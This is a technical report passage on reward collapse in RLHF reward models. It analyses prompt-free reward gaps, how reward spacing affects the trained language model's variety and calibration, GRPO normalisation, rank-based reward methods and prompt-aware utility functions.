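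They tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model with eight billion parameters, on two of the datasets used to train it. With the substituted prompts, the gaps still centred on their original values. So a response that won by a wide margin under its own prompt won by a similar margin, on average, under other prompts.

Their explanation is that a given pair of responses typically appears with only one prompt, because there are far more possible responses than any dataset can contain. A reward model can then lower its training loss by widening the gap between the two responses without considering the prompt. Reward collapse has a related cause. Responses are ranked separately for each prompt, so the rankings don't establish how wide the reward gaps on one prompt should be compared with those on another.

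A reward model can still have either effect without the other. For example, a collapsed model might give "Wellington" 1 and "Canberra" 0 when the prompt asks for New Zealand's capital, and the reverse when it asks for Australia's. Both prompts then have the same reward distribution, but swapping one for the other changes the gap (Wellington's reward minus Canberra's) from 1 to −1.

A model that ignored the prompt and scored each answer by its word count divided by 80 would show the most extreme form of the effect that Mao and colleagues describe, since swapping the prompt would change none of its scores. In the word-count experiment, though, its rewards would be nearly uniform for open-ended questions and form two clusters for closed-ended ones, whereas a collapsed model would give both kinds of question the same distribution. Whether a gap survives a prompt swap therefore doesn't show whether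 reward collapse has been replicated.

It is also unclear how much a gap should change when the prompt is random. A clear, well-written story might deserve a higher score than a garbled one even if the prompt asked for a recipe, since it has some merit as writing. For most such combinations, no labeller has judged which response is better. Mao and colleagues regard the swapped combinations as meaningful queries for a reward model, and for some pairs they clearly are. A model would be wrong, for example, if it still scored "Canberra" above "Wellington" when the question changed from Australia's capital to New Zealand's.

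To separate the two influences, they divide the reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part, which depends on both. For a pair of responses, let $\Delta r(x)$ be the reward gap under prompt $x$. The prompt-free gap $g$ is the number that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x)-g)\big]=\tfrac12.$$

After subtracting $g$, the model has no preference between the two responses on average, so any remaining preference under a particular prompt must come from that prompt. The left-hand side falls steadily as $g$ rises, so bisection can find the solution.

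The result is a kind of average that limits the influence of extreme gaps. If a pair has gaps of 4, 0 and 0 under three equally likely prompts, the prompt-free gap is about 0.98, whereas the ordinary average is 1.33 (the author's example). Under the first prompt, the remaining 3.02 is the prompt-related part. The actual method gives more weight to prompts that would more plausibly have led to the two responses, which partly reduces the problem of pairing a story with a request for a recipe. The simple swapping test drew its prompts at random, without this weighting.

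### When length takes over

Two of the experiments by Mao and colleagues treat length as a misleading clue, whereas the word-count experiment treats it as the true standard of quality. Both used data from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) and a reward model built on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about one billion parameters.

In the first, the longer response was preferred in 80% of the pairs. Under ordinary training, the prompt-free gap for these pairs grew much faster than the prompt-related gap. The prompt-free gap fell for pairs in which the shorter response was better, so the reward model was learning to prefer longer responses. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that asks reward models to pick the better of two responses, was 50.6%, about the same as guessing.

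Mao and colleagues then changed which pairs the model trained on at each step. Their method concentrates on pairs with a small prompt-free gap and saves the others for later. They reasoned that a large prompt-free gap already reflects a bias towards one of the responses. The change raised the average accuracy to 55.8%.

The second experiment made the prompt essential by adding a reversed copy of half of the SHP pairs. Each copy switched which response was preferred and added an instruction to the prompt that justified the switch. The instruction asked for a response as short as possible if the originally preferred response was the longer one, and as long as possible otherwise. A model had to use the instruction to learn from both versions, because without it their preferences contradicted each other.

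Ordinary training on this mixture gave an average accuracy of 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for training on the original pairs alone. The prompt-free part of the reward ended up giving higher scores to the responses the original labellers had rejected. With the new choice of training pairs, accuracy recovered to 51.6%. These figures are averages over three runs.

So a short instruction in the prompt had much less influence on the reward model than it should have. In the word-count experiment, the model apparently used such a sentence, at least under $-1/z$, because otherwise it could not have given the two types of question the same rewards. This may be because the word-count rankings followed one exact rule, so the added sentence was the only further clue that could improve the fit, whereas natural preference data contain many other clues that a model can use instead.

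The method also helped on data without an artificial bias. A reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained on 300,000 pairs averaged 72% accuracy on RewardBench with ordinary training and 82% with the method. This doesn't show that the reward distributions of different prompts became less alike, because RewardBench checks only which response gets the higher score.

Tests that alter the wording of the input also measure a problem separate from reward collapse, though a serious one. *reWordBench*, which tests reward models on transformed prompts and responses, reports that ranking accuracy can fall from over 95% to 73% when the answers to mathematical problems appear in a different format.

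The remedy in *reWordBench* is more closely related to reward collapse than its test is. An extra loss term trains the reward model to give an input and its paraphrase similar scores. Suppose a labeller ranks two correct sentences about Wellington that differ only in wording. The ranking loss pushes their scores apart as if one were truly better, while the extra term pulls them together. On closed-ended prompts, where many answers restate the same fact, the term could therefore counteract part of the artificial spacing. *reWordBench* reports that this training made reward models more robust, including to kinds of rewording they had not trained on, and that language models trained with the rewards produced better outputs. These results don't show whether the spacing between equivalent answers narrowed more on closed-ended prompts than on open-ended ones.

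## What a shared reward distribution does to the trained language model

Song and colleagues object to reward collapse because they expect it to harm the language model trained on the scores. That model should keep writing varied stories when asked for a story, but settle on one answer when asked for the capital of New Zealand. They argue that a reward model with the same spread of scores on both prompts can't help the language model learn when to vary its answers.

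"Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models" (2023) suggests that reward collapse may have contributed to GPT-4's poorer calibration after RLHF, which the researchers said they couldn't verify. A language model is calibrated if the answers it considers 80% likely turn out to be right about 80% of the time. The 2025 version of the paper adds mode collapse as another possible harm. Neither of the paper's experiments trained a language model on collapsed rewards, so both harms are predictions.

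### From scores to probabilities

The mathematics of the reinforcement-learning stage gives a way to examine that prediction. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model, meaning the language model before this stage. The objective already given for InstructGPT, which weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting from the reference model, is highest when

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

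where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible language model is $\pi^*$.

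The formula multiplies the odds between two completions by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their rewards. Suppose the reference model considers four stories equally likely and $\beta=0.1$. The table compares the nearly even scores produced by $U(z)=-1/z$ with the polarised scores produced by the linear utility. (This example and the inferences from it are the author's own.)

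| Rewards | Probabilities after training |
|---|---|
| 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 | 96%, 3.9%, 0.1%, under 0.01% |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 50%, 50%, under 0.01%, under 0.01% |

Song and colleagues recommend evenly spaced scores for open-ended prompts, partly to encourage diverse responses. Here, though, evenly spaced scores lead the language model to write the same story almost every time, while the polarised scores they recommend for closed-ended prompts leave it with two stories.

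The result depends on $\beta$. One measure of variety is the effective number of completions, which is the exponential of the distribution's entropy. It equals 4 when all four stories are equally likely and 1 when one story has all the probability.

| $\beta$ | Even spacing | Polarised scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

When the penalty is strong, even spacing preserves slightly more variety, because its two middle scores are less extreme. Below a $\beta$ of about 0.27, the polarised scores preserve more. As $\beta$ approaches zero, variety depends only on how many completions share the top score.

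The four-story example also exaggerates how much variety would be lost in practice. With very many equally likely stories whose rewards are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, a $\beta$ of 0.1 puts about 63% of the probability on the best tenth. By the same measure of variety, the language model keeps about 27% of the reference model's stories, compared with 50% if half the stories score 1 and half score 0. Even spacing still narrows the output more, but that 27% may include plenty of different stories.

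The best argument for even spacing is that graded scores reflect real differences in quality. If the first story is much better than the second, a language model that mostly writes the first has learned what the labellers wanted. Polarised scoring preserves variety by giving the two the same score, but it also gives a mediocre third story the same score as a terrible fourth one. On this view, better stories are worth the loss of variety.

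The reply works only if the gaps in reward reflect real differences in quality, and a ranking doesn't record how large those differences are. If a labeller put four excellent stories in an arbitrary order, the language model would learn to write only the one ranked first. To keep variety among good answers, the reward model has to give them similar scores, however many there are.

Developers can also change the spacing after training the reward model. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that any increasing transformation of the rewards keeps the ranking but changes the language model that results. In their example, two responses beat an already good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. With ordinary Bradley-Terry rewards and $\beta=1$, training multiplies the odds of the better response against the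 other by about 10, though a person might hardly notice the difference. They propose the reward

$$\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r^{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $r^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the score of a good-enough answer to the prompt. This reward flattens out above the reference score, and the factor falls from 10 to 1.01.

In their helpfulness experiments, they set the reference score to the estimated 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's responses. The transformed rewards gave better results than the raw ones for the same amount of drift from the starting model. Such a transformation could restore some variety among good answers even if the reward model had collapsed. But it couldn't restore differences between prompts, because if every prompt had the same reward distribution, the 85th percentile would also be the same for every prompt, and so would the distribution of transformed scores.

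### Open and closed questions together

The four-story example shows only that even spacing can reduce variety. Song and colleagues object to treating different prompts alike, and the formula partly supports their objection. If two prompts have the same set of rewards and the reference model assigns all the completions equal probability, the trained language model's output is equally varied on both prompts.

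The reference model's output distribution already differs between prompts. It may give reasonable probability to thousands of openings for a story, but to only a few ways of naming a capital. Since training multiplies these probabilities by a function of the reward, much of that difference can remain even when the reward model has collapsed. But the collapsed reward model doesn't train the language model to vary its answers more on open-ended prompts than on factual ones.

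On closed-ended prompts, the polarised scores can do more harm than the evenly spaced ones. In the earlier ranking of "Wellington", "Auckland", "Christchurch" and "Sydney", only the first answer is right. If the reference model again assigns all four answers equal probability, then at $\beta=0.1$ the trained model gives "Auckland" a probability of 4% under even spacing, but 50% under the polarised scores 1, 1, 0 and 0.

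### Calibration

Reward collapse could plausibly make a language model overconfident. Suppose a reward model compares two possible answers to each question. It prefers the right one 99% of the time in geography but only 60% of the time in medieval history, and the reward gap is always 1. At $\beta=0.1$, a language model that started with even odds would end up over 99.99% confident in the preferred answer in both subjects. It would be badly overconfident about medieval history, because the gaps contain no sign that the reward model is less reliable there. (The examples in this subsection are the author's own.)

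A language model can become overconfident even when the reward gaps do reflect this uncertainty. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 60% preference corresponds to a gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Starting from even odds, $\beta=1$ would turn this gap into a probability of 60%, but $\beta=0.1$ would turn it into 98%. Strong optimisation therefore sharpens a language model's probabilities even when the reward model is perfect, so a loss of calibration after RLHF is weak evidence of reward collapse.

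The two causes would affect the language model's confidence differently. With accurate reward gaps, the model would still be less confident in medieval history than in geography, though the difference would be too small, whereas with collapsed gaps it would be equally confident in both. An overall calibration error can't distinguish the two causes, but comparing subjects or types of prompt could.

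### Preference collapse

A language model can also lose minority opinions because of the reference model it starts from. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They trace it to the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the reference model. At $\beta=1$, the trained model's odds between two responses equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds implied by the reward model.

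Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two responses and the reward model reflects this exactly. If the reference model gives the first response 1% of the pair's total probability, the trained model gives it 1.5% (the author's calculation). If the reference model gives it zero probability, so does the trained model, whatever the reward.

Xiao and colleagues looked for such imbalances by sampling pairs of responses from reference models built on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The probability that a reference model gave one response relative to the other was often close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. Length may be one reason, because a response's probability is a product with one factor per token, so a long response can be far less probable than a short one regardless of its quality.

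This bias occurs even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, whereas reward collapse is an error in the reward model. Xiao and colleagues themselves cite the work on reward collapse as an example of a different explanation, overfitting during reward-model training. (Weijie Su is an author of both papers.)

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety directly. Maximising the average of $r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ gives

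$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}},$$

which matches the preferences in the reward model and removes the reference model from the solution. Because this could give too much probability to meaningless text, their practical version applies the new term only to responses that the reference model considers reasonably likely. On Llama-2-7B, it lowered their measure of the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57.

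Fixing preference collapse in this way would make reward collapse more harmful. With the KL penalty, the trained model keeps the reference model's differences between stories and factual questions. In the matching formula, these differences have to come from the rewards. With a collapsed reward model, completions of the same rank would therefore have the same probability for any two prompts with the same number of completions.

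### What group normalisation removes

The formula for $\pi^*$ uses the rewards at full size, but many developers now train with GRPO, which first rescales each reward $r_i$ within its prompt's group of completions. The result is the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't affect the advantages, and neither does multiplying them all by a positive number. The shape of the distribution is all that remains, as these examples by the author show.

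| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 | 1.33, 0.48, −0.48, −1.33 |
| 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

The first two rows are almost identical after normalisation. A reward model that correctly gave four stories nearly equal rewards would have almost the same effect as one that spread their rewards across the whole interval. GRPO therefore discards part of the information that reward collapse destroys, namely how far apart the answers to one prompt are compared with the answers to another, so keeping it in the reward model would make little difference to this kind of training.

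The last two rows still differ, so the number of good answers still matters. If a collapsed reward model gave evenly spaced scores to four answers, two of them right, normalisation would leave the scores evenly spaced instead of separating the right answers from the wrong ones. With only two completions, normalisation removes even the shape of the reward distribution, because any two unequal rewards become advantages of 1 and −1.

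### Rewards based on rank by design

Several methods from 2026 give every prompt the same set of rewards on purpose. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, train language models on open-ended tasks such as planning a trip. For each prompt, they sample $N$ attempts, rank them from 0 (best) to $N-1$ (worst), and assign

$$r_i=1-\frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}.$$

Four attempts always get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which nearly matches the spacing from $-1/z$.

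Their reason is a failure that looks like the opposite of reward collapse. When a language model judge scores each attempt separately, the scores for one prompt bunch together, perhaps between 0.8 and 0.9. In an example from their training, the judge's scores varied randomly by about as much as the attempts differed. GRPO then divides by a small standard deviation, which magnifies the noise. Comparing attempts directly ranks them more reliably, and fixed spacing keeps the rewards from bunching.

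Comparing every pair among eight attempts takes 28 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues cut this to 14 with a tournament. They first compare each attempt with a baseline attempt, which the language model produced by always choosing its most likely next token. They then use the results to seed a knockout bracket. In their test on travel planning, the tournament worked nearly as well as comparing every pair, with an average win rate of 32.5% compared with 32.9%.

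In the main experiments, the language model trained with ArenaRL won 41.8% of travel-planning comparisons against a fixed set of baseline answers, while one trained with GRPO on separate scores won 16.4%. On research reports, they won 64.3% and 25.2% of the comparisons in which they produced a valid answer. The ArenaRL model produced a valid answer 99% of the time, and the GRPO model only 17%.

The evenly spaced rewards may not account for all of these gains, because ArenaRL and the GRPO baseline also give their judges different evidence. ArenaRL's judge receives each attempt's reasoning and tool use, while the baseline's judge receives only the final answer.

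*RankBuffer* (2026) reduces the work of ranking by keeping earlier responses to each prompt for comparison. A judge places each new response between two stored ones, then ranks any new responses that fall in the same interval. The rewards are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, with a separate term for correct formatting. Across four benchmarks of open-ended writing and chat, this method averaged 3.83 points higher than the best method that scored responses separately.

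One of its experiments tested whether the forced separation helps. When responses in the same interval shared a reward instead of going through the second ranking, the average score fell from 57.27 to 54.34. So the finer distinctions carried useful information, at least by the standards of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, the language model that judged all four benchmarks. The same model also judged the training responses, so part of the benefit could come from learning to write responses that it scores highly.

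*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of turning a judge's preferences into rewards. The first counts how many other responses in the group each response beats. If the judge's preferences form a consistent order, eight responses win 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 comparisons, so every prompt again has the same evenly spaced rewards. ArenaRL and RankBuffer use the same rewards up to a shift and a change of scale, so after normalisation the three methods differ mainly in how they obtain the ranking.

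The second way counts how many of a fixed set of reference responses each new response beats. Several new responses can beat all of them and tie at the top, so the reward distribution can differ between prompts. With eight-billion-parameter reward models and language models that reasoned before answering, the second way scored 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended chat, and the first scored 38.7%. When a majority of eight judgements decided each comparison, the scores were 41.3% and 40.0%. A conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, scored 33.2%.

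Both ranking methods did better than the conventional reward model. Removing the shared distribution added only a small gain, which may have another cause. The paper attributes it to the reference responses, which give a more stable comparison because they stay fixed while the language model changes.

The paper also argues that differences in reward should be proportional to differences in quality, and that counting wins achieves this. Counting wins can't do so in a consistent ranking, because neighbouring responses always differ by exactly one win, whether they are almost equal in quality or far apart. The evenly spaced rewards still worked well, even though they lack the proportionality that the paper calls necessary for an effective reward.

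### Whether the shared distribution is a defect

These results suggest that giving every prompt the same distribution isn't always harmful. They don't contradict the recommendation by Song and colleagues, who would also choose nearly even spacing for travel plans, research reports and stories. The disagreement would be over closed-ended prompts, where there is less evidence. Accuracy on the mathematics problems of MATH-500 was 38.8% before reinforcement learning, and rose to 46.4% with the first version of RRC and 42.0% with the conventional reward model. The language model therefore still improved at questions with right answers when rewards were evenly spaced, though accuracy doesn't measure calibration or variety.

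Rewards spaced evenly by design also differ from those of a collapsed reward model. The ranking methods use new judgments of the language model's current responses, so they need only a reliable order. A collapsed reward model has to score responses it has never seen, and its even spacing on the training data doesn't guarantee that it will order new responses correctly.

A strict ranking is most likely to do harm when the answers are equally good. If all eight sampled answers correctly name Wellington, one of them still gets the lowest reward, with an advantage of about −1.5. If the judge orders the answers at random, the effects on the language model tend to cancel out over many groups. If the judge has a consistent bias, the effects add up. For example, if it prefers longer answers, which Zhang and colleagues list among the weaknesses of such judges, the model learns to pad correct answers.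 The same bias would affect stories, but a ranking of stories can also reflect real differences in quality.

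## Choosing the utility function by prompt

The remedy that Song and colleagues propose keeps the rankings and the sum over pairs, and changes only the utility function. A developer labels each training prompt by how open-ended it is, picks a utility function to suit the label, and trains one reward model on all the prompts together. If $U_x$ is the function chosen for prompt $x$, and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are its completions from best to worst, training maximises

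$$\sum_x\;\sum_{i<j}U_x\big(R_\theta(x,y_i)-R_\theta(x,y_j)\big).$$

This objective is called prompt-aware. Each prompt's contribution to it still has a maximum, and a flexible enough model can still reach all of these maxima at once. But the scores that reach the maximum can now differ between a story prompt and a question about New Zealand.

Song and colleagues use the utility function $z$ for closed-ended prompts, $-1/z$ for open-ended ones, and the log-sigmoid for prompts that mix the two. The table gives the best scores for eight completions, which the author calculated. The third row uses the version of $-1/z$ from Song and colleagues' experiments.

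| Prompt | Utility function | Best scores |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-ended | $z$ | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mixed | $\log\sigma(4z)$ | 1, 1, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0, 0 |
| Open-ended | $-1/(z+0.1)$ | 1, 0.91, 0.76, 0.59, 0.41, 0.24, 0.09, 0 |

The label affects only the training objective. When the reward model later scores a new completion, it receives only the prompt and the completion, so it has to infer from the prompt's wording how widely to spread the scores. That should be easy for "Write a short story about your best friend" and harder for a request to explain a historical event, where the facts have to be right but can be told in many ways.

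### Functions that work in training

In theory, $-1/z$ applies only to positive differences, where the higher-ranked completion already has the higher score. But an untrained reward model orders many pairs wrongly. A pair in the right order with a gap of 0.1 contributes $-10$ to the sum, while the same pair in the wrong order contributes $+10$, so training would favour the wrong order. The logarithm is undefined for negative differences.

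Song and colleagues therefore trained with the modified functions, which are $-1/(z+0.1)$ and $\log(z+0.1)$ for positive differences. For negative differences, each function continues as a straight line from its value at zero, which is $-10$ for the first and about $-2.3$ for the second. A pair in the wrong order now has lower utility the further apart its scores are, so training pushes the scores back towards the right order.

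The offset also limits the slope. At the start of training, a model gives most completions similar scores, and at a difference of 0.01 the slope of $-1/z$ is 10,000. With the offset, the slope at that difference is about 83, and it never exceeds 100 for positive differences. The offset changes the best scores slightly. For four completions, the middle two move from 0.68 and 0.32 to 0.69 and 0.31.

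Even a slope of 100 is far steeper than that of the linear utility, which is always 1. When two completions have almost equal scores, a pair from an open-ended prompt can therefore affect training up to 100 times as strongly as a pair from a closed-ended one. (This comparison is the author's own.) The imbalance doesn't matter at the exact optimum, where every prompt has its best scores. Before then, a model that can't fit every prompt at once will mostly fit the open-ended ones. A developer could reduce the imbalance by multiplying one of the functions by a constant, which leaves its best scores unchanged.

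### The word-count experiment with two utilities

The word-count experiment included a prompt-aware run as well as the runs with one fixed utility. The prompt-aware run used the linear utility for questions labelled closed-ended and the modified $-1/z$ for those labelled open-ended. During training, the rewards became nearly uniformly distributed for open-ended questions and polarised for closed-ended ones. The same difference appeared on the 16 test questions.

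This experiment is the main evidence for the claim that prompt-aware utilities "significantly alleviate reward collapse". It shows that one network can learn two reward distributions at once and apply them to new questions. The experiment had no mixed questions, so it did not test the log-sigmoid's role for mixed prompts.

The experiment made the task easier than it would be with ordinary data. Every label was correct by construction, and each prompt included a sentence stating its type, so the model didn't have to infer it. The closed-ended questions also had two balanced groups of answers, the only split that the linear utility's best scores can match.

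The experiment also can't show that the model learned anything about the answers beyond their order. The theory predicts that if the developers had swapped the two utility functions, the rewards would have swapped too. Answers whose lengths ran evenly from 10 to 80 words would have received polarised rewards, and answers whose lengths formed two clusters would have received nearly evenly spaced ones. A run with swapped functions would be a useful control because it would show how much the lengths themselves affect the rewards when a prompt is given the wrong utility function.

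### Where the labels would come from

Real prompts don't include a sentence stating their type. Song and colleagues suggest three ways to label them, none of which they tested: annotators could rate open-endedness on a scale from −1 to 1, a language model could judge it, or developers could measure how much the responses to a prompt vary.

An annotator's rating of how open-ended a prompt is could select the utility function directly. On a scale from −1 (most closed-ended) to 1 (most open-ended), a rating $t$ could select $z^{|t|}$ when $t$ is negative, $\log z$ when it is zero, and $-z^{-t}$ when it is positive. The utility would then range from linear at $t=-1$ to $-1/z$ at $t=1$, but most of the change in rewards happens near the closed-ended end. With four completions, the second-best score falls from 1 at $t=-1$ to 0.82 at $-0.5$, 0.72 at 0 and 0.68 at 1 (the author's calculation). The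 same disagreement between two annotators would therefore barely change the rewards for a story prompt but could change them a good deal for a nearly factual question.

**A language model as judge.** In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort queries from real chatbot conversations by whether they allowed several valid responses or only one. This gave 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed-ended ones, so labelling at this scale is practical, although they report human checks for only 100 of the open-ended queries.

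Some language models classify prompts much more accurately than others. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked language models to sort prompts into eight types of task. Commercial models matched the intended type about 85% of the time, and open-weight models about 50%. Choosing a utility function needs only two or three categories, so some of these errors wouldn't matter. For example, classifying a request for advice as creative writing would still lead to $-1/z$.

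Prompts that don't fit the division are a harder problem. One of the eight types covers questions with many verifiably correct answers, such as "Name one Spanish-speaking country." GPT-4o's sorting rule would make this prompt open-ended because several responses are valid, but each answer is either right or wrong, so for assigning rewards the prompt is closed-ended. If it were treated as open-ended, $-1/z$ would put "Peru" well above "Chile" just because a labeller happened to list it first. Mathematics problems, in another category, have one correct result but several valid methods, so a developer would have to decide whether the rewards should reflect the result, the method or both.

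The measured variety of responses depends on the language model as well as the prompt. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 responses from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended queries, and measured similarity by comparing embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a query exceeded 0.8. A rule that labels a prompt closed-ended when its responses are similar could therefore misclassify most of these queries.

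*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes that reading of the similarity scores. It finds that 20% to 32% of pairs of responses to the same prompt exceed 0.8 even when they express different ideas, partly because all answers to one prompt have much in common, and that a change in prompting reliably increases the measured variety. The criticism casts doubt on how repetitive language models are, but this source of labels is unreliable either way, because variety understates how open-ended a prompt is if the models do repeat themselves, and the embeddings measure variety poorly if they don't.

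Variety can also be misleading on factual questions. Jain and colleagues sampled five responses to questions with one correct answer, and got about two different answers on average when they raised the temperature (which makes sampling more random) or made a generic request for diversity. At least one of the two must be wrong, so a model's uncertainty about a capital city could make the question look open-ended.

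Their better measure of variety uses a language model to judge whether two responses differ in a way that matters for that type of task. On 105 pairs, the model agreed with human judgements much more closely than embeddings did, especially for questions with a single answer. But the model must first be given the type of task, so this measure can't be used to determine it.

### The search for later tests

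A limited search found no later test of prompt-specific utility functions. The closest experiment, also by Jain and colleagues, changes a later stage of training. They started from DARLING, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards responses for variety as well as quality, and made its measure of variety depend on the type of task. In preliminary runs, this increased meaningful variety on tasks that call for it, compared with both ordinary GRPO and the original DARLING. It also allowed training to suppress variety on questions with one right answer.

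That result supports treating types of prompt differently, but it is weak evidence about the choice of utility function, because the added signal directly measures how much the language model's responses differ. A prompt-aware utility only changes the spacing between the reward model's scores, and under a weak KL penalty, evenly spaced scores can reduce variety more than polarised scores do.

### What the label adds, and what it leaves out

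With a prompt-aware utility, the training objective depends on how open-ended each prompt is as well as on the rankings. It still includes no information about how much better one completion is than another, so under $-1/z$, four equally good stories get the same set of scores as four of very different quality.

Reward collapse therefore continues within each category. With three utility functions, prompts with the same number of completions each get one of three reward distributions, instead of all sharing one. A finer scale of open-endedness would give more distributions, but prompts with the same rating would still share one. Whether this is good enough depends on how much prompts of the same type differ. It might be acceptable for short factual questions with similar success rates, but less so for stories, where the completions for one prompt may all be good and those for another mostly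 poor.

Other methods make the reward specific to the prompt. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) generate a rubric for each prompt before training, along with programs that check hard requirements such as a length limit. Their method needs no human preference data and no separately trained reward model. They report better ranking of responses and gains in reinforcement learning on several open-ended benchmarks. If all the responses to a prompt meet its rubric, they can all score high, which isn't possible under a ranking loss that is minimized by the same set of scores for every prompt. The quality of the rewards depends on the rubric, and a poor rubric could miss, for example, what makes a story good.

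### When seven of eight answers are right

The best scores are symmetric around one half, so the linear utility fits a closed-ended prompt only when half its completions are right. Suppose eight people answer the question about New Zealand's capital, seven of them correctly. The linear utility gives 1 to the four highest-ranked answers and 0 to the rest, so three correct answers get the same score as the wrong one. The utility $-1/(z+0.1)$ gives the lowest-ranked correct answer 0.09, which is little better than 0.

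An even split is also unusual when a language model writes the completions. Suppose each of its eight answers is independently right with probability 0.9, and labellers always rank right answers above wrong ones. Seven or eight of the answers will be right on 81% of questions, and exactly four on about one question in 200. On average, 3.2 of the eight scores will be at the wrong end of the scale. If each answer is right with probability 0.5, the average is still 1.1. (These are the author's calculations.) As the language model gets better at factual questions, the remedy gives low rewards to correct answers more often.

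An annotator who can recognise a closed-ended question could often mark each answer right or wrong instead. Keeping only the comparisons between right and wrong answers would then give every right answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0, as in the earlier example with dropped ties. This takes more work than labelling each prompt once, but it records how many answers are right. It doesn't help when all eight answers are right, because no comparisons are left.

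The remedy also gives no basis for comparing one prompt's completions with another's. *Poolwise* (2026) attributes this limit, for the Bradley-Terry loss, to the fact that adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves the loss unchanged, and makes a similar argument for any utility that depends only on score differences. With scores between 0 and 1, eight excellent answers to one prompt and eight poor answers to another both average one half.

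### Pairs leave nothing to choose

Most public preference datasets have two completions per prompt. The best scores are then always 1 and 0, whatever the utility function, so choosing the function by prompt has no effect at the exact optimum. To use this remedy as intended, a developer would usually have to collect longer rankings, and could instead spend that budget on several labels per pair or a rating for each completion.

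The choice of loss can still affect how training on pairs proceeds. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) lists several alternatives to the standard Bradley-Terry loss, including a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between the two rewards once it reaches a set margin, and a version with an adjustable temperature. The aim was to widen the margin between chosen and rejected responses, and the choice of loss didn't depend on the type of prompt. A developer could assign such losses by prompt type and stop training early, which might give closed-ended pairs wider gaps than open-ended ones. But the gaps would depend on the learning rate and the stopping point as well as the utility functions, so the developer would lose the direct control over the reward distribution that makes the remedy attractive.

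### Matching a chosen distribution

Song and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the utility function requires judgement, but say practitioners may choose the one that suits their purpose. This defence is reasonable when a developer already knows how the rewards should be distributed. The ordinary log-sigmoid also imposes a shape on the reward distribution, though nobody chose it for that reason, and choosing the function by prompt at least makes the choice explicit.

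The paper leaves for future work the problem of finding a utility function that produces a given distribution. This report's own argument for the case of four completions shows how narrow the options are. The best scores are $1$, $1-a$, $a$ and $0$, and an interior optimum satisfies $U'(a)=U'(1-a)+U'(1-2a)$. If $a$ were $1/3$ or more, the middle gap, $1-2a$, would be no wider than $a$. The slope of a concave function doesn't increase as the gap widens, so $U'(1-2a)$ would be at least $U'(a)$. Adding the positive term $U'(1-a)$ would make the right-hand side larger than the left, contradicting the equation. So $a$ is always below $1/3$, and the middle gap is always the widest.

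A developer who believed that most stories are middling, with one standout and one failure, might want scores such as 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, but no increasing, concave utility function can produce them. Such a function also can't produce 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0 for a prompt with three good answers and one bad one, because those scores aren't symmetric. To get either set, the developer would have to weight some comparisons more heavily than others or use a loss that isn't a sum over pairs. The developer would also need a reason, beyond the prompt's label, to believe that the completions differ by those amounts.

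## Using the strength of preferences to separate prompts

Annotators can record how strongly they prefer one completion to another. If the loss uses these strengths, the scores that minimize it can differ between two prompts with the same ranking. Some methods instead estimate preference strengths from a reward model's own scores, but only strengths collected from people add information that a ranking leaves out.

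### Margins from annotators' ratings

Meta collected such ratings for its Llama 2 language models. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, annotators chose the better of two responses and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (a category that also covered "unsure"). The loss for each pair was

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big),$$

where the margin $m$ depends on the rating. One version used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and another used a third of those values. A pair with a margin of 3 needs a gap of 3 to reach the loss that a pair with no margin has at a gap of zero.

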